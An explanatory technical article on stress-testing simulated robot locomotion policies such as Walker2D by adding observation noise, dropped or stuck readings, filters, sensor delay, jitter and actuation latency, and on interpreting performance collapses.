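# Observation noise, sensor delay and actuation latency as stress tests for control policies

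## Simulated control loops and what noise and delay change in them

All physical robots have some observation noise, sensor delay and actuation latency in their control loops, but most simulators include these effects only if an experimenter adds them. Observation noise is random error in the readings a robot's controller receives, not in the robot's true state. Sensor delay is the time between a physical state occurring and the controller receiving a reading of it. Actuation latency is the time between the controller issuing a command and the command taking effect.

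The omission matters because legged robots now commonly learn to walk in simulation (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*). Engineers train a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and adjusts the rule to collect more of a numerical reward. They then move the finished policy to the robot. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) warned in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the usual simulated benchmarks leave out latency and incomplete sensing, so high scores on them can mislead. A stress test deliberately adds these imperfections to the simulator and measures how much of its performance the policy keeps. Such a test is fairly easy to run, but a collapse in performance is harder to interpret, and the interpretation depends on exactly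 what the simulator had idealised.

### A simulated walking task

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a standard test problem that runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its robot is a flat two-legged figure with a torso, thighs, lower legs and feet, and it moves only in a vertical plane. The state consists of nine positions and nine velocities, which fully describe the figure at one instant. The policy receives an observation containing 17 of these 18 numbers, all except the distance travelled. The action consists of six torques, each between −1 and 1, at the hips, knees and ankles.

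A control step is one cycle in which the policy reads an observation and issues an action. In Walker2D it lasts 0.008 seconds, or four physics steps of 0.002 seconds, which gives 125 decisions per simulated second. While the figure is upright, each control step earns the reward

r = 1 + v − 0.001 × (sum of the six squared torques),

where v is the forward speed in metres per second. An episode runs for 1,000 control steps, eight simulated seconds, and ends early if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres or the torso tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The return is the total reward over the episode, and the nominal return is the return in the unmodified simulator.

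Under this reward, a walker that keeps up 2 m/s for the whole episode collects about 3,000. Full torque at every joint throughout would subtract only 6, so violent actuation is barely penalized, whereas a fall loses all the reward from the remaining steps. A return of 1,000 can come from a walker that stands still for eight seconds or from one that runs at 2 m/s and falls a third of the way through. Any report of a stress test should therefore give episode length and speed alongside the return.

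### The simulator that waits

A typical simulated experiment runs its steps in sequence. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) lists them in order: the program converts the action into a control signal, advances the physics by a constant interval, extracts the sensor values, assembles the observation and the reward, makes a learning update if one is due, and computes the next action. Simulated time passes only during the physics step, so a policy's score doesn't depend on how long it takes to compute an action.

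Ramstedt and Pal (2019) call this turn-based interaction in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The state does not change before the action arrives, which is more realistic for chess than for walking. Walker2D simplifies control further by giving the policy exact readings and applying exactly the torque it commands at each joint.

Simulations still commonly pause while the policy computes. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, this means that a slow response doesn't reduce the simulated time available for the task. The main experiments of *Homeward* (2026), which concerns manipulation policies under changed camera views, also advance the physics only after the policy has returned its action. In other designs, computation takes up simulated time. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes an environment that advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies a default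 action, typically doing nothing, if the policy has not yet submitted one. The benchmark *Roboclock* (2026) achieves a similar effect through replay. It saves the simulated state and measures how long the policy computes, then restores the state and advances it under the earlier commands for that length of time, plus a fixed delay for the control interface, before applying the new command.

### One cycle of a physical loop

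A physical robot cannot pause. Its control usually runs in layers. According to Frey and colleagues, a locomotion controller typically issues target joint positions about 50 to 200 times a second, and motor controllers turn those targets into currents or torques roughly 200 to 1,000 times a second. Each pass from sensor to motor involves sensing, filtering, transmission, inference (the policy's own computation) and motor response.

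Encoders measure the joint angles, and an inertial measurement unit in the body measures angular velocity and acceleration. The four-legged Minitaur in *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had no sensor for the position of its body or the contact forces at its feet. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical counterpart to a simulated four-legged benchmark. The benchmark's observation has 105 numbers, and the robot's has 24. The paper lists the simulated contact forces among the quantities that are hard to obtain on hardware. A simulator supplies joint positions and velocities without error, but the motors on the 300-dollar quadruped in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) report only position. Velocity has to be calculated by dividing the difference between successive positions by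 the short interval between them, which magnifies the error. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.101 radians in position and 3.17 radians per second in the derived velocity.

**Filtering.** Software fuses the raw signals into an estimate of the body's orientation and motion, and often smooths them. Lee (2026) notes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a low-pass filter, which suppresses fast changes and lets slow ones through, adds phase lag, meaning that the smoothed signal trails the true one. Filtering out noise therefore adds delay, and the two perturbations tend to occur together on hardware, although a simulator can switch them on separately.

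Sensors transmit readings to the computer that runs the policy, and the computer transmits commands back. The industrial arm that Mahmood and colleagues used sends a status packet every 8 milliseconds. Over a cable, the packets arrived between 7.8 and 8.6 milliseconds apart, but over Wi-Fi the gaps ranged from 0.2 to 127 milliseconds. This step-to-step variation in delay is called jitter.

**Inference.** The robot keeps moving while the policy computes. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a camera-guided arm needed about 40 milliseconds in all, with about 30 to get the images to the computer, 5 to process them and 5 to run the network. Computing time falls between sensor delay and actuation latency as defined above, so a test that includes it has to count it as part of one or the other.

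**Motor response.** A simulated joint often has what *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) calls an ideal actuator, with zero latency and infinite bandwidth, so it follows a command however fast the command changes. A physical motor has limits on current and voltage, slack in its gears, and less available torque at high speed, so the delivered torque can differ from the command in size as well as timing. Cheap parts make this mismatch much worse. Weddington and colleagues measured a delay of 76 milliseconds in an 8-dollar servo, against less than 5 milliseconds in motors costing 200 to 500 dollars.

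Total latency varies widely between machines. *Mind the Phase* (2026) reports an end-to-end latency of 2 to 5 milliseconds on the quadruped Spot, and *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) gives 7.5 milliseconds for two other legged robots, ANYmal and TYTAN. Measured in Walker2D control steps, 7.5 milliseconds is about one step, the camera-guided arm's 40 milliseconds is five, and the cheap servo's 76 milliseconds is between nine and ten. The length of a control step varies by task, so a delay of "three steps" has no physical meaning without its value in milliseconds.

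### How noise and delay hide the state

Most reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions and rewards. In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Walker2D fits this model when its readings are exact and immediate. The latest observation then contains everything relevant to the future, so a policy needs no memory of earlier ones.

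A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the policy receives observations that do not fully determine the state. Noise has this effect. Suppose the torso leans either slightly forward or slightly backward, and the error in the reading is larger than the lean. A reading of "upright" then fits both cases, although they call for opposite torques. Earlier readings would help to tell the cases apart, because independent errors tend to average out, but a policy without memory cannot use them.

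Delay works differently, since a late reading can be perfectly accurate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) writes the case of delayed actions as

s(t+1) ~ P( s(t+1) | s(t), a(t−τ) ),

which means that the next state depends on the present state and on the command issued τ steps earlier. The latest reading contains no trace of the commands still on their way. With sensor delay, the policy receives the state of k steps ago, and the robot's present position depends on the k commands it has carried out since. Two walkers with identical old readings can by now be in quite different postures.

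With a constant delay, the process becomes an MDP again if the observation includes the recent actions. Ramstedt and Pal prove this for a policy that takes exactly one step to compute, where the state and the last action together serve as the new state. Weddington and colleagues give the general form for a delay of k steps, which combines the state with the last k actions. In a deterministic simulator, the old state and the actions since then determine the present state exactly, so a constant delay destroys no information in principle, though it makes the information harder to use. This result does not hold under jitter, because the length of the delay is then hidden. With noise, no fixed number of past readings restores the full state in general.

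### Frozen policies and retrained policies

The term "robustness test" is used for two experiments that measure different things. In a frozen-policy test, the experimenter trains a policy in the unmodified simulator, stops all learning, then runs the policy with noise or delay switched on and compares its return with its return without them. In a retraining test, the experimenter trains a policy from scratch with the noise or delay already on and evaluates it under the same conditions.

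Ibarz and colleagues advise training a policy in one MDP and evaluating it in another, chosen according to what the policy should generalise to. Testing a frozen policy under added noise or delay follows this advice, because the noise or delay is the difference between the two MDPs. Retraining the policy with the same noise or delay removes that difference.

The frozen-policy test measures whether an existing policy tolerates the change. It cannot show whether the task is still feasible, because the policy was never trained to handle delayed readings. The retraining test measures whether the training algorithm can find a policy that tolerates the change. One successful policy proves that the task is feasible under the perturbation, but a failure shows only that this algorithm found no such policy with these inputs and this amount of training. If a report doesn't state whether the retrained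 policy receives the action history or only the delayed reading, its result is nearly uninterpretable, because the two sets of inputs define different problems.

### Four explanations of a collapse

Suppose the return falls to a small fraction of its nominal value once noise or delay is on. Four explanations are available.

*Simulator exploitation* occurs when a policy earns return through features of the simulator that the physical system lacks, such as exact state or unrealistic contact. Lupu and colleagues found policies that moved their simulated robot forward by jittering its feet very fast. This worked with the simulated contact between foot and floor, but the physical robot could not reproduce it. If such a trick depends on exact readings and precise timing, a small perturbation could remove the return it earns.

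A controller can show *ordinary fragility* without relying on a trick. Its mechanics can be sound, but it can still fail when feedback arrives late. For example, the correction for a forward lean arrives after the lean has changed, pushes too far, and makes a larger correction necessary in the other direction. Tan and colleagues identify latency as one of the main causes of instability in feedback control, and note that instantaneous feedback in a simulator makes the range of stable controllers much larger than it is on hardware. A hand-designed controller with no learned component can fail in the same way.

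*Failed training* applies when the policy was trained under the perturbation. A good policy may exist that the algorithm did not find. One reason to expect this with delay is that many algorithms assume an MDP, and latency breaks that assumption. Ramstedt and Pal argue that even when including the action history restores it, a standard algorithm still has to learn from data how a command passes through the delay before it can value that command correctly.

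*Physical impossibility* means that no policy could do the task with those readings and motors, for instance because the robot falls beyond recovery before the first useful correction can arrive. This depends on the length of the delay, but also on how fast the body falls, how strong its motors are and how predictable the ground is. Weddington and colleagues cite delays of 100 to 160 milliseconds between motor command and sensory feedback in animals, which can still walk.

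Both explanations can be true at once. A policy may get part of its return from faulty contact physics and also be fragile for ordinary reasons, but the test measures only a single combined drop. A lower return after retraining is also ambiguous, because the nominal return used for comparison may have included gains that no physical robot could achieve. Separating the explanations requires further tests that vary one idealisation at a time.

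## Adding noise, dropped readings and stuck readings to the observations

Exact sensing is the easiest idealisation to remove, because it only requires adding one function between the simulator and the policy. *Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a guide for the MuJoCo-based robot simulation framework robosuite, describes how the framework samples the true value and passes it through a corrupting function. At each control step, such a function takes the true reading x(t) and gives the policy a corrupted reading y(t).

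In the table, ε(t) is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Δt is the length of the control step in seconds.

| Fault | Reading the policy receives | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian noise | y(t) = x(t) + σ ε(t) | Electrical noise in the sensor |
| Constant bias | y(t) = x(t) + b, with b fixed for the episode | A joint encoder with a slightly wrong zero position |
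| Slow drift | y(t) = x(t) + b(t), where b(t+1) = b(t) + s √Δt ε(t) | A gyroscope whose zero wanders |
| Time-correlated noise | y(t) = x(t) + n(t), where n(t+1) = ρ n(t) + σ √(1−ρ²) ε(t) | Vibration, or estimation errors that take time to fade |
| Quantisation | y(t) = q × round(x(t)/q) | An encoder with a limited number of counts per turn |
| Dropped reading | y(t) = 0 for k steps | A lost signal that the software replaces with a default |
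| Stuck reading | y(t) = the last value before the fault, for k steps | A driver that keeps repeating an old reading |

A simulation can combine these faults in the order they tend to occur on hardware. Bias, drift and noise mostly arise in the sensing element, rounding happens when the electronics digitise the signal, and readings often go missing in transmission. The simulation would therefore add bias, drift and noise first, then round the reading, then drop or freeze it.

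### Setting the size of each error

Many training configurations use uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise, in which every error between −a and a is equally likely. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of a/√3, so noise of ±0.01 radians is about as large as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.006 radians. *Source code for omni.isaac.lab.utils.noise.noise_model*, from the widely used robot-training framework Isaac Lab, includes both kinds. Either kind can be added to the reading, multiplied by it or used in its place, so "noise of 0.1" is ambiguous unless the report also names the distribution and the operation.

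*CrossBFM* (2026), which trains controllers for several humanoid robots, simulates bias by adding fixed offsets of up to 0.01 radians to the joint encoder readings, on top of the random noise. Berkeley Humanoid Lite's *Domain Randomizations for Training Locomotion* allows 0.02 radians for calibration error. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) also offsets the inertial sensors, by up to 0.005 radians per second for the gyroscope and 0.1 m/s² for the accelerometer. Each joint needs its own offset, since one shared value would shift every joint in the same direction. According to its *Release Notes*, Isaac Lab changed its bias model to apply a separate bias to each feature, so the same settings may produce different tests in different versions.

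On a physical robot, an encoder offset affects the motor controller as well as the policy, because both read the same encoder. If the encoder is wrong by 0.02 radians, the motor settles 0.02 radians away from the commanded position. A simulation that corrupts only the policy's copy of the reading omits this effect.

Simulating drift requires a rate at which the error builds up. *State Estimation for a Humanoid Robot* (2014) modelled the error of an inertial measurement unit as white noise plus a randomly wandering bias, with both sizes taken from the datasheet. Datasheets usually give white noise as a density, in units per square root of a hertz, and dividing that density by √Δt gives the standard deviation of one reading. Multiplying a drift rate by the square root of the elapsed time gives the typical size of the drift. At that study's rate of 0.0001 m/s³/√Hz, the accelerometer bias wanders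 by only about 0.0003 m/s² during an eight-second Walker2D episode, but by 0.006 m/s² in an hour. To test a policy against drift in short episodes, an experimenter should start each one with an offset that has already built up.

Some sensors have errors that none of these formulas reproduces. The soft four-legged robot in *SENSE-STEP* (de Kam, Shahabi and Della Santina, 2026) has force-sensing suction cups for feet. The cups' readings depend on earlier loading as well as the present force (hysteresis), and may drift slightly under a sustained load.

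Quantisation with step q adds an error with a standard deviation of about q/√12. In a good encoder this is negligible. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) assumes a resolution of 0.000012 degrees for an industrial encoder, about a thirtieth of its assumed noise. An encoder with 4,096 counts per turn has steps of 0.0015 radians, which can matter a good deal when software calculates velocity from the readings.

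### Why white noise is often the mildest fault

Averaging 25 readings reduces the error from white noise to a fifth but leaves a constant bias unchanged. A policy without memory cannot average its readings, but the robot's body has a similar effect. White noise pushes a joint one way and then the other within a few milliseconds, and the limb's inertia smooths out much of the variation, whereas a bias pushes the joint the same way at every step.

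Time-correlated noise lies in between. At ρ = 0.9, errors in Walker2D fade over about 76 milliseconds. The average of a long run of readings is then 4.4 times as uncertain as with white noise of the same σ, although each individual reading is no less accurate. A policy can therefore pass a test with white noise at σ = 0.1 and fail with correlated noise at the same σ. *Object-Centric Dexterous Manipulation from Human Motion Data* (2024) lists the two kinds separately in its training configuration, with standard deviations of up to 0.001 for correlated noise and 0.002 for uncorrelated noise.

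The ranking reverses when software calculates velocity from successive positions. A constant offset cancels in the subtraction, but white noise grows. If each position reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, then the velocity estimate

v(t) = (y(t) − y(t−1)) / Δt

has an error with standard deviation √2 σ/Δt. The factor √2 appears because the variances of two independent errors add. For σ = 0.001 radians, about a seventeenth of a degree, the velocity error is 0.07 radians per second at 50 readings a second and 1.4 radians per second at 1,000. The encoder is the same in both cases. Running the loop faster reduces delay but makes this estimate twenty times noisier.

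Consecutive velocity errors are also correlated, because each position error enters one velocity estimate with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. Adding independent noise to the velocity does not reproduce this correlation. Adding noise to the position and having the simulator compute velocity from successive noisy positions is more realistic. The humanoid with foot-mounted sensors has motors that do not report velocity, so its developers estimate velocity from position in the same way on the robot and in the simulator.

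The formula also provides a check on published settings. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) trained a quadruped that also gets its joint velocities by numerical differentiation. It used uniform noise of ±0.05 radians in position and ±0.5 radians per second in velocity, ranges chosen to reflect the real measurements. White position noise of that size, differenced 50 times a second, would give a velocity error with a standard deviation of 2.0 radians per second, seven times that of the velocity noise used in training. Both ranges can be right if much of the position error changes slowly, or if the robot smooths its velocity estimate.

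### Dropped and stuck readings

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) provides a suite of simulated control tasks with dropped and stuck readings built in. The experimenter sets the probability that a fault begins and the number of steps it lasts. Each component of the observation fails independently, with a dropped component becoming zero and a stuck one keeping its last value.

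Even a small failure probability per sensor can affect a large share of observations. Suppose a working sensor fails with probability 0.01 per step and stays out for five steps. It works for 100 steps on average between failures, so it is out for 5/105 of the time, or about 5%. With 12 independent sensors, the chance that all of them are working at a given step is (100/105)¹², or about 0.56, so at least one is out about 44% of the time.

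The same arithmetic shows how sharply severity rises across the suite's three preset levels. The suite's walker has 18 observation components and its humanoid has 67. The figures below assume that a new fault can begin only in a working component.

| Level | Probability per step and length | Each component out | All 18 walker components working | All 67 humanoid components working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
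| Easy | 0.01, 1 step | 1% | 84% | 51% |
| Medium | 0.05, 5 steps | 20% | 2% | under 0.001% |
| Hard | 0.1, 10 steps | 50% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The same setting is therefore a much harsher test for a robot with more sensors. At the medium level, the humanoid almost never receives a complete observation.

Independent failure is also a strong assumption. A broken encoder removes both a joint's position and its velocity, and a lost packet can remove the whole observation for one cycle. To imitate packet loss, an experimenter should drop all components at once. With the numbers from the first example, the policy would then receive nothing in 5% of cycles and a complete observation in the rest.

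A dropped reading is reported as zero, and the harm this does depends on what zero means for that sensor. Zero is a plausible joint velocity, but a torso height of zero would mean that Walker2D's torso is on the floor. If the software measures joint angles from a default pose, an angle of zero means the joint is in that pose. A stuck reading starts out correct and gets worse as the robot moves. For a joint turning at 5 radians per second, it is wrong by 0.2 radians after five Walker2D steps. This may explain why Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found stuck sensors less harmful than dropped ones at low levels. An exact zero or an exactly repeated value is unlikely in a noisy signal, so a policy could in principle detect either fault, but it needs memory to recognise a repeat.

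### Scaling and placement

An experimenter has to decide how much noise to add to each channel. Matching the noise to the sensor's specification tests whether the policy would tolerate that sensor. Scaling it to the spread of the signal, for example to 10% of each channel's standard deviation during normal walking, makes the noise comparable across channels with different units. But signals vary more when a robot runs fast than when it walks slowly, so this second method tests a running policy with more noise than a walking policy on the same robot.

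Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add noise with the same standard deviation to every channel, at preset levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. Because the noise is in raw units, 0.3 is an error of 17 degrees in a joint angle but a small error in the velocity of a fast-swinging leg. A policy that collapses under this noise may be failing because of very large errors in only one or two channels.

The size of the noise that reaches the policy also depends on where in the processing chain it is added. Most software rescales observations before the policy reads them. mjlab's *Observations*, which documents a training framework built on MuJoCo, applies noise first, then clips the values to a permitted range, then scales them. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg* specifies the same order, so in both frameworks the experimenter sets noise in physical units. If the scaling multiplies joint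 velocities by 0.05, noise of ±1.5 radians per second added before scaling reaches the policy as ±0.075. Adding ±1.5 after scaling would be equivalent to adding ±30 radians per second before it. If the software normalises with a running mean and variance, the experimenter should freeze both before testing a frozen policy. Otherwise the noise inflates the variance, the software shrinks every signal, and the policy receives inputs on a different scale from those in training.

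Reward and termination should use the true state. If Walker2D's check on torso height used a reading with noise of σ = 0.3 metres, a walker standing at a true height of 1.25 metres would count as fallen on about 7% of steps, and the average episode would last about 14 steps. The return would fall sharply even if the noise did not affect the policy.

Retraining a policy with noise also requires deciding whether to add noise to the critic's inputs. The critic is a second network that many algorithms train to estimate future reward, and it is not needed on the finished robot. *GS-Playground* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to every sensor the policy reads but gives the critic clean signals, and *Mind Your Steps* (2026), on accurate foot placement by humanoids, does the same. This makes learning easier without giving the policy any information it would lack on the robot. Both mjlab and Isaac Lab control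 noise through a switch for each group of observations, and in Isaac Lab the switch is off by default. If an experimenter sets noise levels but leaves the switch off, no noise is added and the test will show no loss of performance.

Corrupting all channels together imitates a robot more closely, but corrupting one at a time shows which reading the policy depends on, although the policy may compensate by using a clean channel that carries similar information. A more drastic test is to replace a channel completely. When De Kam and colleagues replaced their robot's inertial and ground-force signals with random noise, its locomotion became significantly worse. The policy evidently used those signals, but random values also mislead it, so performance may have dropped more than it would have if the sensors had stopped reporting.

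### Filters between the sensor and the policy

A first-order low-pass filter moves its output a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reading:

z(t) = z(t−1) + α (y(t) − z(t−1)), with α = 1 − exp(−2π f Δt),

where f is the cut-off frequency, above which the filter increasingly suppresses the signal. For slow movements, the output trails the input by about 1/(2πf) seconds. A cut-off of 5 Hz gives 32 milliseconds, or four control steps in Walker2D, and at that task's 125 readings a second it reduces white noise to about 35% of its original size. Raising the cut-off to 10 Hz halves the delay to 16 milliseconds but lets through about half of the noise. The best setting depends on whether noise or delay harms the controller more.

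The filter barely affects slower errors. Noise with a correlation time of 100 milliseconds keeps about 93% of its size after a 10 Hz filter, and a constant bias passes through unchanged.

In *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used such a filter when they tested a policy with noise. They had trained the policy to keep a simulated Valkyrie, NASA's 137-kilogram humanoid, on its feet after pushes. The simulator sampled the state 500 times a second and passed it through a first-order Butterworth filter with a cut-off of 10 Hz, and the policy issued actions 25 times a second. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the state and σ = 0.1 to the actions, and reported that the policy handled both.

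They attribute the tolerance of observation noise to the filter and only the tolerance of action noise to the policy. If the noise was independent in every 500 Hz sample, the filter would have cut σ from 0.5 to about 0.12 before the observations reached the policy. The result therefore reflects the filter more than the policy. It is also hard to relate to a sensor, because the same σ applied to 47 quantities ranging from joint angles to contact forces. If the noise was added in raw units, 0.5 would be 29 degrees for an angle but negligible for a force of about 670 newtons on each foot. A constant offset of the same size would have been a more informative test, because the filter cannot remove it.

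If the robot has a filter, noise should enter before it, as it does on hardware. Reporting the noise's standard deviation before and after the filter lets readers judge how much noise the policy itself tolerated. A second run with noise added directly to the policy's input tests the policy separately from the filter.

Training with noise can replace filtering the observations. *Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured position errors with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres and rotation errors of 0.025 radians on its real system, and added noise of that size in simulation instead of running a filter on the robot. According to the paper, the noise makes the policy more conservative and stops it from learning very agile movements that exploit quirks of the simulated physics. Conservative movement would also reduce ordinary fragility, so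 better performance after such training doesn't show whether the noise reduced that fragility or stopped the policy from exploiting the simulator.

### Noise levels in current use

Published noise ranges for the same quantity vary widely. For joint velocity, *Physics-Guided Residual Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Narrow-Path Traversal* (2025) uses ±0.01 radians per second, *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) uses ±1.5, and Berkeley Humanoid Lite goes up to 2.0. The widest position noise, ±0.1 radians, is in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), which trains humanoids to withstand pushes and get up after falls.

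The numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. ProtoMotions' *Domain Randomization & Sim2Sim*, the documentation for an NVIDIA framework for simulated humanoids, gives empirical levels that make the policy robust and states that they are not calibrated to particular sensors. Menlo's *Domain Randomization*, a robot developer's guide, uses much smaller ranges based on known mismatches between simulator and robot.

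| Configuration | Joint position (rad) | Joint velocity (rad/s) | Body angular velocity (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physics-Guided Residual Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Narrow-Path Traversal* | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Menlo | – | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| *CrossBFM* | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Mind Your Steps* | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ProtoMotions | 0.01 | 0.5 | – |
| *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* | 0.05 | 0.5 | – |
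| *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

*Mind Your Steps* and ProtoMotions use Gaussian noise. Where the noise is uniform, the figure is the largest possible error.

Sensor errors vary even more than the settings. The industrial encoder in *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* has an assumed noise of 0.0004 degrees, or 0.000007 radians, about a thousandth of the smallest position setting in the table. The noise that Weddington and colleagues measured on their 300-dollar quadruped exceeds every joint setting in the table. For a low-cost inertial sensor, the contact-detection study assumes a gyroscope bias of up to 3 degrees per second, or 0.05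 radians per second, which is ten times the largest gyroscope offset used for the humanoid with foot-mounted sensors. Training with only zero-mean noise would not expose a policy to this kind of persistent error.

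## Adding sensor delay and actuation latency

Experimenters simulate sensor delay and actuation latency with a buffer, a queue that holds each reading or command for a set number of control steps.

### A buffer for a fixed delay

For a sensor delay of d control steps, the buffer sits between the simulator and the policy:

```
at the start of an episode:
    fill the buffer with d copies of the initial reading
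at each control step t:
    add the new reading x(t) to the back of the buffer
    remove the reading at the front and give it to the policy
```

The trace below uses d = 2 for a robot that is starting to fall forward.

| Step | True lean (degrees) | Buffer after adding the reading | Policy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 1 |
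| 4 | 10 | 3, 6, 10 | 3 |

At step 4, the delayed reading makes the policy correct a lean of 3 degrees when the true lean is 10. To check the code for off-by-one errors, an experimenter can pass the step number through the buffer in place of a reading. With a delay of d steps, the output at step t should be t − d from step d onwards.

Actuation latency needs the same kind of buffer, but this one holds commands and sits between the policy and the simulator, so that the simulator applies a(t−d) at step t. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' suite has such buffers for observations, actions and rewards. UniLab's *Latency Budget*, a guide for a robot-training framework, documents the simplest case, a switch that makes the simulator execute the previous action instead of the current one. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of simulated tasks, includes a ready-made observation buffer, but the delay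 must be a fixed whole number of steps.

### Delays shorter than a control step

A buffer that updates once per control step cannot represent a 12-millisecond delay in Walker2D, where each control step lasts 8 milliseconds. Updating the buffer once per physics step, every 2 milliseconds, solves this. A command then takes effect six physics steps after the policy issues it. Within each control step, the simulator applies the command from two control steps ago for the first 4 milliseconds, then the command from one control step ago for the remaining 4.

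MuJoCo has supported arbitrary sensor and actuator delays since version 3.5.0, released in February 2026. It stores the delayed values as part of the physics state, so any code that saves and restores a simulated state has to include them.

### Jitter, lost packets and reordering

The obvious way to simulate jitter is to draw a new delay at every step and look up the reading of that age. This can make time run backwards. If the delay is one step at step 10 and three steps at step 11, the policy receives the reading from step 9 followed by the one from step 8. A network can deliver packets in that order, but a driver that checks timestamps discards the older one. A more faithful simulation gives each packet its own arrival time:

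```
when the simulator produces reading x(t):
    with probability p, discard it (a lost packet)
    otherwise draw a delay and store x(t) with arrival time t + delay
at each control step:
    find the most recently measured reading that has arrived
    if it is newer than the reading in use, switch to it
    give the reading in use to the policy
```

Suppose the readings from steps 0, 1, 2 and 4 have delays of 1, 3, 1 and 1 steps, and the network loses the reading from step 3.

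| Control step | What arrives | Reading in use | Its age in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Reading 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Reading 1, discarded as out of date | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Reading 4 | 4 | 1 |

The policy never receives a reading three steps old, although one packet took three steps to arrive. The ages of the readings it receives therefore differ from the delays the experimenter sampled, and a report should give the ages.

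*Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method to keep readings in order. At each step, the simulator moves forward by zero, one or two readings from the last one it delivered, so the delay grows by one step, stays the same or shrinks by one, within a range from zero to a maximum. If the three moves are equally likely, the delay averages about half the maximum, so a varying delay "of 12 steps" is a milder test on average than a fixed delay of 12.

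Delays on real networks also come in bursts. The 127-millisecond gap that Mahmood and colleagues recorded over Wi-Fi would leave a Walker2D policy without a new reading for almost 16 steps. Delays drawn independently around a small average would almost never produce such a gap. Some frameworks have settings that make delays persist. An example in the documentation of lav2, a simulation library, combines lags of up to three steps with an update period of three steps and a 0.66 probability of holding the previous lag. If the robot is available, replaying a recorded sequence of delays avoids the need to choose a distribution.

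If the hardware supplies timestamps, the observation can include the age of each reading, which is otherwise unknown to the policy because of jitter. Wang and colleagues leave this to future work and note that some sensors and network messages don't have timestamps.

### Different delays for different sensors

Joint encoders, inertial sensors and cameras rarely have the same delay, so a realistic simulation needs a separate buffer for each. Even identical sensors can have different delays. Menlo's *Simulation Training Environment* documents the training of a legged robot whose computer polls the motors one after another over a shared cable, so data from the first joints is the oldest when the policy runs. The simulation therefore delays the first group of joints by zero to two steps and the second by zero to one, and leaves the last group undelayed. The physics engine Newton likewise applies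 a separate lag to each joint's commands.

When joint readings have different delays, the policy receives a posture that the robot never had. If two joints turn at 5 radians per second and one reading is 10 milliseconds older than the other, their relative angle is wrong by up to 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. Menlo does not give the length of a "step" in its settings. Its observation delays belong to a loop that runs 200 times a second, which suggests that a step is 5 milliseconds and the largest delay is 10 milliseconds. If the steps were instead those of the policy, which runs 50 times a second, the largest delay would be 40 milliseconds and the error up to 0.2 radians.

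### The equivalence of sensing, inference and actuation delay

With fixed delays, it makes no difference to the policy where in the loop the delay occurs. Let sensing take k₁ steps, inference k₂ and actuation k₃. The state at step t reaches the policy at step t + k₁, the policy finishes its computation at t + k₁ + k₂, and the resulting command acts on the robot at step t + D, where

D = k₁ + k₂ + k₃.

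Every torque therefore depends on the state D steps earlier, however the delay is divided between sensing and actuation. The policy also lacks the same amount of information in each case, because the latest reading never includes the effects of the D most recent commands.

Wang and colleagues state this as a theorem and credit it to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (2003). That paper covers delays in observations, actions and costs, and shows how to convert a delayed decision process into an undelayed one that differs only in its larger state space.

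The theorem provides a strong check on test code. A deterministic policy without memory should produce exactly the same run with a sensor delay of three steps as with an actuation latency of three steps, provided that the observation buffer starts with copies of the initial reading and the command buffer starts with copies of the policy's response to that reading. The theorem also means that separate sweeps over the two kinds of delay can measure the same thing twice. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies under each kind and report similar performance for both.

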